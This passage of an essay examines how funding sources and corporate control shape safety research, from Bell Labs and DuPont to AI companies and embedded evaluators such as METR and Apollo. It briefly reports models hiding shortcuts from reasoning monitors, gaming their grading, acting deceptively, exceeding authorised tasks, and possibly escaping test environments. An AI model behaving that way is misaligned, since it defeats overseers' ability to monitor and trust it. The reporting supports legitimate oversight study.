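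Each team may spend up to $1.5 million over 12 months on salaries, overheads and other research costs. The programme funds computing separately, with no fixed limit, so a team does not have to choose between paying a student and running a large model. This addresses one of the main ways universities depend on AI companies, though the programme still needs the companies to provide their models.

Only American universities and military academies can lead an AI Forge project, so a non-profit research organisation such as Redwood cannot. Each university may submit one proposal per round. The lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval before they can take part in the pitches. AI Forge is a real alternative to Coefficient Giving for university scientists, but it does much less for the independent groups that rely on Coefficient most.

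The programme has also been slow to start. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for such a programme in July 2025. Nearly 130 institutions responded to DARPA's first call in June 2026, but in August the website still showed no active projects or published results. Proposals for the second round were due on 6 November. Teams must submit a five-page summary, then pitch to the programme's governing council, then negotiate a contract with Riverside Research, which administers the awards. By comparison, Coefficient approved Tsimerman's institute in 12 days.

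DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months to keep up with the technology. Since each project lasts a year, a team could find halfway through that its question was no longer on the list.

Congress may also help researchers without choosing what they study. The same House committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024 and gives scientists and students computing power, data and tools. Roll Call quotes Obernolte's concern that without it, advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". Shared computers would let a university team train and test its own models, but would not give it a company's data on how people use its products.

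## Corporate research laboratories

In a corporate laboratory, the company that funds the research also employs the researchers. For much of the twentieth century, the American telephone company AT&T funded Bell Labs, one of the most productive scientific laboratories in the world. Its success is surprising if Arrow was right that private enterprise underinvests in basic research, since we would then expect companies to be poor places to do it.

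### How telephone bills paid for basic science

AT&T could afford open-ended research because it had almost no competitors. In 1956 it owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the short-distance ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler et al., 2017). AT&T's group of companies was known as the Bell System. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from the group's own manufacturer, Western Electric, which used the discoveries of Bell Labs.

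Regulators limited AT&T's rate of return by letting it charge only enough to cover its costs and earn a fair profit on its investment, so callers paid for its research. AT&T's revenue in 1956 was $2.9 billion, so a research programme costing $29 million would have taken about five cents of a five-dollar telephone bill. A company with competitors can't pass on this cost as easily, because a rival with no laboratory can charge five cents less. In *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, the law professor Tim Wu compares the higher prices to a tax on Americans that paid for basic research.

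A secure income also let AT&T wait for research to produce profits. A company can count on profiting from a discovery that takes twenty years to become useful only if it expects to survive that long, and AT&T expected to be running the telephones for decades.

Large companies were also more likely to find a use for unexpected results, because they made more things. When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would solve the problems of electrical communication. Harold Arnold, its first head of research, wanted to cover fields from metallurgy and optics to physiology and psychology. But even AT&T could not use most of its patented inventions. A federal investigation in 1934 found that it owned or controlled 9,255 patents but was using only 4,225 of the inventions.

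Monopoly alone probably doesn't explain Bell Labs, since plenty of monopolies have never built anything like it. Galambos (2011), in *Theodore N. Vail and the Role of Innovation*, gives much of the credit to Vail, the chief executive who reorganised AT&T and changed its culture.

By 1950 Bell Labs had 6,000 employees, four of whom would later win the Nobel Prize in physics. Its scientists developed the solar cell and the transistor, a small amplifying device. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) uses the transistor's invention as a case study of basic research in industry. Wu writes that AT&T hired the best people it could find and left them more or less free to follow their interests.

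### The 1956 decree

The public did not get the full benefit of these inventions until the government intervened. In 1949 it sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment and tried to separate the company from Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep the Bell System whole. The government and AT&T settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of other industries and license all its existing patents free of charge. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force.

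Watzinger and his co-authors used the decree to measure how much Bell's patents had held back other inventors. They counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, since new patents cite the older ones they build on. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with other firms' patents from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations by 1949.

Until 1954 the two groups gained citations at almost the same rate. Bell's patents pulled ahead in 1955, the year after AT&T had offered compulsory licensing to settle the case. The gap closed in 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years, the decree increased other companies' citations of Bell's patents by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those by large, old companies by only about 6%. AT&T had been charging royalties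 of only 1–6% of the sales price, so for a small firm the harder part may have been getting a deal with such a large company.

All of the increase in innovation came from outside telecommunications, the industry the government had been trying to open up. AT&T's operating companies still refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made, so a rival could use Bell's technology but had few customers for what it made. The published version of the study (Watzinger et al., 2020) also found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

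Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, partly because patent examiners add some of them. But the timing fits the decree closely, and companies that gained nothing from the free licences did not start citing Bell's patents more. Watzinger and colleagues also note in a summary of the study that the result does not depend on transistor patents.

After the decree made its patents free to license, Bell built on them a little less and moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter. The other companies' gains were larger than this loss.

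The failure in telecommunications is the more useful result for AI safety. An AI company could publish a method for testing its models and let anyone use it, but the method would be of limited help to researchers who couldn't run it on the company's newest model or see how customers use that model.

### The answering machine

Bell Labs also worked on an invention that its owner, AT&T, did not want people to use. In a six-month trial in 1934, an answering machine built by the engineer Clarence Hickman took messages from people who called the laboratory. AT&T did not offer the technology to customers for another 17 years, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*, which draws on research by the historian Mark Clark.

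Clark found the reason in AT&T's archives. Executives feared that people would stop using the telephone for delicate conversations if the other person might be recording them. One wrote in 1930 that even a reasonable chance of being recorded "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". Businessmen, for example, might worry that someone would use a recorded remark to undo a written contract. AT&T told Bell Labs to stop its research on magnetic storage. For some years AT&T and its federal regulator also banned customers from using other companies' answering machines, according to Recording History's *AT&T’s Response*.

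Wu's further claim that AT&T concealed Hickman's research for more than sixty years, until Clark found his laboratory notebook, is too strong. *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape*, which Hickman published in the Bell System's own technical journal in the 1930s, describes his method in detail. Earlier machines had to pull a steel wire past the recording head at six to ten feet a second. Hickman magnetised a thin steel tape through its thickness instead of along its length, and got good sound at 16 inches a second. AT&T let him publish the physics but held back the answering machine, which the article does not discuss.

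AT&T also doesn't deserve all the blame for the delay, because Hickman's steel tape might never have sold well. German engineers moved from solid steel to coated tape, which was lighter and cheaper, and a captured German machine recorded Bing Crosby's American radio show in 1947, as MIT Technology Review's *Making Steel Speak* describes.

The executives were also wrong about their own interests, since people kept using telephones after recorders became common. A company may suppress research over a threat that does not exist, so outsiders can't assume a sensible company will publish everything that is commercially harmless.

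### Dyes, lead and the climate

The answering machine threatened only AT&T's revenue. A corporate laboratory faces a harder test when it finds that its owner's product injures people.

In the early 1930s the pathologist Wilhelm Hueper warned the chemical company DuPont that its dye workers were likely to get bladder cancer, as dye workers in Europe had. DuPont soon found cases, set up the Haskell Laboratory to study the toxicity of its chemicals, and hired Hueper. He gave dogs beta-naphthylamine, a chemical used to make dyes, and they developed bladder tumours.

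Hueper and two colleagues published this result in 1938, after DuPont had dismissed him. He had also wanted to see how workers were exposed to the chemical. By his own account, managers cleaned up one area before he visited, and DuPont kept him out of the dye works after he complained to its leadership. *When Science Isn't Enough* (Michaels, 1995) describes how American manufacturers kept exposing workers to such chemicals long after the evidence was public.

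For some forty years, Robert Kehoe was the leading American authority on lead. His Kettering Laboratory was part of the University of Cincinnati, but the makers of leaded petrol paid for much of its work, and Kehoe was also medical adviser to one of them, the Ethyl Corporation. His main principle was that leaded petrol could stay on sale until somebody proved that it did harm (Nriagu, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*), but few other laboratories had the money to look for proof.

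Kehoe found lead in people who had no special exposure to it, and concluded that some lead in the body was normal and harmless. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked out the age of the Earth, realised that these people had been exposed too. He had learned to measure tiny traces of lead and knew that contamination was everywhere. In a 1965 journal article, he argued that typical lead levels were not natural, and estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. Kehoe reviewed the article and favoured publishing it because he thought it would reveal Patterson's ignorance.

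The American Petroleum Institute, which had funded some of Patterson's research, ended its support. The US Public Health Service did not renew its contract with him, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off a panel on lead in the air. Patterson could carry on because he had a university post and other funding. It is hard to prove why any one funder dropped him, but having both public and industry money did not protect him from losing support from both.

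Exxon's climate research was good, and a lot of it was public. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every known projection that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the method of comparison, 63–83% were consistent with later warming. On average, they predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, and they were at least as accurate as those of academic and government scientists.

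Supran and Oreskes's earlier paper, *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), compared what ExxonMobil told different audiences. About 83% of the company's peer-reviewed papers and 80% of its internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12% of its paid newspaper columns did, and 81% expressed doubt. Many of the columns came from Mobil before it merged with Exxon in 1999, while most of the early research was Exxon's, so the contrast is less direct than it looks. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it knew about climate change and misled the public.

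*Better, Faster, Cheaper* (2004), a law review article on suppressed technologies, describes a lawsuit that medical researcher Maurice Bloch brought against the drug company SmithKline over a dietary supplement he had licensed to it. Among other things, Bloch alleged that SmithKline had suppressed its own tests showing that long-term use of its drug Dyazide depleted the body's magnesium. In 1988 a federal court found a real factual dispute about whether SmithKline had suppressed the tests, but it did not rule that Bloch was right, and the accusation was never clearly resolved.

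### Why some findings came out

Companies have sometimes published damaging findings as well as harmless ones. Hueper's tumour findings and many of Exxon's climate projections appeared in scientific journals. Few people outside the field read a journal article, so a company can tolerate one if its customers and the government hear something more reassuring.

The companies gave up general knowledge that others had or could soon get, and kept control of the more specific part that would have changed what happened to their products. DuPont did not need to hide that beta-naphthylamine caused tumours in dogs, since European doctors had suspected it for years. But only DuPont could show Hueper how much of the chemical its factory workers were breathing and touching. Hickman could explain how to magnetise a tape but could not sell people an answering machine.

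It also mattered whether a scientist had an employer outside the industry. Patterson's career survived the loss of his contracts because a university employed him and provided his laboratory. An industrial scientist relied on the company for both his salary and access to its factory. Hueper lost his access to DuPont's dye works and then his job at the company.

These cases are a biased sample. Historians know about AT&T's fears because its archives survived, but they would not know about a finding that a company suppressed completely. Laboratories must also have found many dangers that their owners quietly fixed and nobody wrote about.

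### What AI companies study

Frontier AI companies have a lot of money but lack the monopoly AT&T had. They compete to release better models every few months, so a ten-year safety project is harder to justify, and a published discovery may help a rival the next month. On the other hand, a safety researcher who leaves one company can join another, whereas a telephone engineer who fell out with AT&T had few other potential employers.

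Strauss and colleagues counted research papers from five AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with two authors from OpenAI and two from elsewhere counted as half a paper for OpenAI. The table covers all their generative AI research, not only safety research.

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
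|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Google DeepMind alone | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI alone | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic alone | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

The companies published fewer than half as many papers as the universities but received about 50% more citations. After the same adjustment, the universities had 438 papers on safety and reliability and the companies had 255. Safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers, 16% compared with 12% for the universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety papers than any of the six universities.

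The companies owed this lead to research on alignment, which means making a model act as people intend, and on testing. Universities had much more influence in research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants differently by race. Strauss and his co-authors think commercial incentives explain part of the pattern, but also point to a belief, common among the founders of this kind of research, that the greatest danger is a future model acting on its own. Someone who sincerely held that belief would study alignment regardless of who funded the work.

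The subject counts, from a keyword search of all the generative AI papers, fit the commercial explanation better in some places than in others.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false answers and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
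| Behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Relative to their total output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation roughly a third as often. One possible reason is that customers notice when a model gets the code wrong, while misinformation may hurt people who aren't customers. But the two groups wrote equally little about flattery and persuasion, where a company might have most to hide. None of the papers in this category dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

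These are rough measures. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and an AI model sorted the safety papers using only titles and abstracts. The dataset counts Anthropic's and OpenAI's research blog posts as papers, and it leaves out one OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations. It also stops in March 2025, before AI agents became common at work, and it can't include companies' unpublished findings.

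### What AI companies admit

AI companies publish some of their own mistakes. In October 2026 Google described one in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for bad behaviour. During one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning, which taught the model not to mention them. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

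Every company that trains such models can learn from this, and Google did not have to disclose it. The mistake is also fairly comfortable to admit, because it was an accident and supports Google's existing policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. In the same document, Google discloses something a little less comfortable, which is that Argon itself tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

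OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A corporate safety laboratory is supposed to achieve this kind of result. People outside OpenAI could not have stopped the release, and probably could not have tested the model at all.

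A company can stop a release without publishing what it found. Other developers would like to know what made the model more deceptive, but they cannot learn that from the news that OpenAI shelved it. DuPont's managers, too, could have made their factory safer without explaining anything to other dye makers. The public would gain most if companies both acted on their safety findings and published them.

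### Complaints from the staff

Some researchers say their employers have become less willing to publish. *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (Heikkilä and Morris, Financial Times, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month wait for some "strategic" papers on generative AI. Current and former staff also said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, for fear of looking hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses, and the company said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

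The figures that Strauss and his co-authors collected are consistent with the first complaint. Published research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. It also fell at Microsoft and at three universities that had no products to protect, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. DeepMind was also turning from a pure research laboratory into the maker of Gemini, which would have left its staff with less time to write papers.

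A six-month wait would have made little difference to Hueper's findings, since the chemical stayed the same, but AI models change much faster.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 and told colleagues that his team was struggling to do rigorous analysis while also acting as an advocate for the company. Wired reported this in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (2025), along with other people's claims that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that as a leading AI developer it should build solutions as well as publish research about problems. The company also said it had expanded its economic research.

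Kwon's argument is partly reasonable, since a company that can fix a problem should do more than describe it. But the fix may take years or may not work, and meanwhile workers and governments would like to know about the problem. Outsiders can't settle either dispute without seeing the unpublished papers. The complaints came mostly from anonymous or departing staff, and the companies have not given outsiders a way to check their denials.

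### The case for working inside

Joe Carlsmith has worked for both a philanthropic foundation and a corporate lab. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, where he led a team that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave.

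Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that one goal of his old team was to write reports that a thoughtful person who did not trust the foundation's staff could still follow, and then accept or correct. That is close to an ideal of public research, but a researcher writing a report can only try to persuade the people who build a model. At Anthropic, he can help write the model's instructions, see how it responds, and suggest changes before millions of people use it.

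The best argument for doing safety research inside a company is that researchers can work close to the systems they study. Bell Labs offers some support for this, since its scientists did well partly because they were close to a working telephone system and its problems. Also, if everyone who worried about AI refused to join an AI company, someone less worried would write Claude's constitution.

The drawback is that the company employs its own critics. Carlsmith showed his essay to the communications staff of both organisations before he published it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. There was nothing sinister in that, but a researcher who depends on a company for his salary and for access to the models he studies has two reasons to be careful about what he writes, as Hueper had at DuPont.

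An insider's best work may also produce no public record. If Carlsmith persuades Anthropic to remove a dangerous flaw from Claude, Claude's users will be safer, but another company may release a model with the same flaw because nobody told it what to look for.

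## Company money handed out by independent bodies

AI companies create much of the need for safety research, so there is a good case for making them pay for it. But a company that pays for research usually also chooses the researchers and can stop funding them. An independent body is meant to prevent this by choosing which research to fund and publishing the results whether or not the company likes them.

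### What makes an intermediary independent

Any industry can set up a body and call it independent, so it helps to check who appoints the people who choose the research, whether the funder can cut off the money, whether researchers can publish results without the funder's consent, and whether they can get the data they need.

Appointments matter because a payer that picks the board rarely has to interfere later. The American tobacco industry, for example, created its own research committee. An evenly split board can still favour the payer. If a company names five of ten members and every grant needs six votes, its members can't approve anything alone, but they can block any study they dislike. They could also produce industrial selection by voting only for honest scientists whose methods seldom find harm.

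Control over the money matters most after an unwelcome result, as Clair Patterson found when he lost the American Petroleum Institute's support. Suppose a company promises an intermediary $25 million over five years but can reconsider every year. A damaging study at the end of the second year would put the remaining $15 million at risk. If the company had handed over the whole sum at the start, it could take nothing back, but the intermediary would still worry about renewal as the fifth year approached. A law that forced companies to pay would remove that worry, though it would leave the intermediary dependent on legislators.

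A payer can also limit publication without a veto, by delaying a report or cutting parts of it. Companies have good reasons to protect some information, such as trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but if the payer decides what qualifies, the intermediary's freedom to publish depends on the payer's restraint.

Funding can't give researchers access to data that a company holds, as Meta's control over the 2020 election study showed. An intermediary for AI safety could have an excellent board and a large endowment and still be unable to fund a study of an unreleased model, because only the company that built the model can grant access to it.

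### Two pools of money

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its backers, along with philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. The institute is public, so the companies don't own the body that distributes their money.

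The backers have not published how much each gave, so it is hard to judge how much the project depends on the companies. Losing all of the companies would hardly affect the project if they provided £2 million of the £27 million, but if they provided £20 million, its staff would have to think about how the companies would react to a grant, even if nobody at the companies ever mentioned one.

The project's subject also suits the companies. Strauss and colleagues found that alignment, unlike misinformation or medical uses, is already a strength of company research. A company can therefore give to an alignment fund without paying for much research it would rather avoid. The fund may freely choose excellent projects, but only within a subject its corporate backers were happy to support. The Coca-Cola example shows the same limit on independence, but the limit is milder here because alignment research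 can turn up embarrassing faults in a company's models.

The AI Safety Fund has closer ties to industry because the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, supports it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the fund among the five principal supporters in 2025 of FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. The other four were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington.

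FAR.AI plans to use the combined money to expand its technical staff from 15 to more than 30 and to start a team that will develop ways to verify AI developers' safety claims. Some of the companies' money may therefore help pay for checks on the companies. An intermediary should make this possible, and having several funders makes it safer for FAR.AI to try. FAR.AI could probably survive losing a tenth of its budget if the AI Safety Fund withdrew after a critical report, but losing half would be a greater threat.

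FAR.AI says that diverse funding helps it stay independent while it works with AI companies. Diverse funding does help with financial independence, but funders can't give FAR.AI's researchers access to a model if the company that owns it refuses.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, soon after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field, Anthropic and OpenAI began to offer some outsiders access like an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with that access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

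Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and offices and can see about as much as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

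OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company.

These evaluators don't distribute company money, so they aren't strictly intermediaries, but they stand between a company and the public in much the same way. They also have something that a pooled fund can't buy.

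#### Who pays them

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment under this kind of access, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Under a similar arrangement, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce and its staff accept no payment, while OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

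If evaluators refuse payment from a company, their salaries don't depend on pleasing it. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Free computing from the company is harder to refuse, because an evaluator can't study an unreleased model on its own machines. A company that wanted to slow an investigation could provide too little computing, although the evaluator could then complain in public.

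Philanthropic donors have helped pay for evaluations that AI companies don't fund themselves, even though these companies are among the richest in the world. This protects the evaluators from the companies' influence but makes them more dependent on a small number of patrons and foundations. An intermediary could in principle solve both problems by collecting money from every AI company and paying the evaluators itself. Governments could also pay, and Anthropic has set 15 December 2026 as the target date for a proposal on how they might support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

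Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier AI companies. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million. The inspections would look for security problems before a model's release, such as ways for it to escape from a closed test environment. The prize gives companies a reason to allow inspections but can't force them to, and the amount is a small incentive for a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic.

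Goodfire is in a more complicated position than the non-profits. It will use its own software to look inside OpenAI's models, and though it plans to publish, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it that a non-profit lacks.

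#### What they can see

Apollo, one of OpenAI's evaluators, has six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. METR, another evaluator, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

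Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. It can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the reasoning they write before they answer. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

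Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all. None can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

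These limits matter because an outsider often doesn't know what to ask for. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator who receives a thousand test results may not realise that the company ran a second set, but an engineer who worked on the tests would know. That engineer may be unwilling to mention it if OpenAI has to be told about the conversation first.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Evaluators can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls well short of what Altman promised, but he is glad it exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it and he considers the partners credible.

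The companies also have some control over who carries out the evaluations. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and can reasonably check for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company has more influence when it chooses the organisations, because it could invite groups whose methods it already likes and never need to reject an individual.

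#### What they can publish

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories the two sides set beforehand, but Anthropic decides whether a particular fact belongs in one of them. METR may tell readers that Anthropic required a removal and whether the missing material was important to METR's conclusions.

METR published the results of this arrangement on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, since a speedup could leave people less time to notice dangers in each new model. Over eleven weeks, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use.

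METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate came largely from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. The best estimate was that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That might mean that Anthropic's earlier progress had looked slower than it was, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

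Readers can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is reasonable and may even serve safety, since a rival that learned how Anthropic had accelerated its research might speed up its own. But the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence that Anthropic chose to hide. METR did publish a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

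Deeper access seems to have made publication harder. Earlier in the year, METR had carried out a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which let it study their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, an evaluator who sees more of a company's secrets will reach more conclusions that depend on them.

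OpenAI's terms are stricter in some ways. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders can already test released models, so the ban covers the systems the public knows least about. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report and could act on a serious finding, but other developers and governments would not learn of it from Transluce.

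Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the system's records. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it gives the company influence over whether Apollo can publish some of the most useful evidence.

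OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to delay publication. If a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit, a short delay gives OpenAI time to fix it. After a long delay, the report could describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced.

#### Whether they survive unwelcome findings

METR has already published several things that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the company's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one so readers could see what had changed after Anthropic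 promised revisions.

Anthropic then gave METR more access. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI wrote in its November announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, that METR had recently stress-tested the company's monitoring and that the two had preliminarily agreed on another assessment of it.

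This is better treatment than Hueper got from DuPont. But none of these findings required a company to withdraw a profitable product, and in both reviews METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about risk. The arrangement has not yet been tested by a finding that would cost a company billions of dollars.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would fail that test. He writes that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke at will whatever authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also notes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from judging Anthropic.

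He is right about the authority, since nothing in these agreements has the force of law. But his article appeared in September, before METR published its November reports, in which it was more willing to criticise Anthropic than he might have expected. Expelling METR would also be damaging for Anthropic, because everyone would ask what METR had found. The damage would be greatest while the public was following the issue, and it would be much easier to let an agreement expire quietly in a year when AI was out of the news.

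The social ties are harder to remove. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked at the same few companies or know people who work there, so excluding them all might leave nobody competent to do the job. OpenAI's protocol includes conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which can reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

The table applies the four tests to two older cases and three of the new arrangements.

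| Company or industry, and researcher | Who chose the researcher? | How could the payer or host end the work? | Who controlled publication? | What could the researcher examine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont and Hueper, 1930s | DuPont | By dismissing him, as it did | Hueper published his animal results after he had left | Laboratory animals, but not the dye works after he complained |
| American Petroleum Institute and Patterson, 1960s | The institute, for its share of his funding | By ending its support, as it did, though he kept his university post | Patterson and the journal | His own measurements, with no need for company data |
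| Anthropic and METR, 2026 | Anthropic | By withdrawing access | METR, but Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories | About as much as Anthropic's own risk teams |
| OpenAI and Transluce, 2026 | OpenAI, which also approves each person on site | By withholding access or not renewing the pilot | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions and bar results on internal-only models | A handful of models and selected tests |
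| OpenAI and Apollo, 2026 | OpenAI | By withholding access or not renewing the pilot | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some staff statements | Selected models, training data and approved employees |

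## How concentrated AI safety funding is, and where the wealth comes from

Evaluators such as METR avoid depending on AI companies by relying on donors, so their independence rests partly on how many donors there are.

Concentrated funding can mean that a research field has few funders, few decision-makers or few sources of wealth. Funders are the organisations that pay out grants. Decision-makers are the people whose judgement determines who gets them, and several funders may follow the same advisers. Sources of wealth are the businesses and investments the money originally came from. If ten foundations with separate staffs all depended on shares in one company, a fall in the share price would hurt all ten. A single foundation with ten donors from ten industries would have steadier finances, but a researcher it turned down would have no other funder to apply to.

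### Measuring the concentration of funders

Manifund's Trace database lists more than 800 funders of AI safety, but counting them gives a funder who paid for one workshop the same weight as Coefficient Giving. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure competition, gives more weight to bigger funders. It is the sum of the squares of each funder's percentage share of the total. Ten equal funders would have 10% each, so the index would be ten times 100, or 1,000. It would be 5,000 for two equal funders and 10,000 for a single funder.

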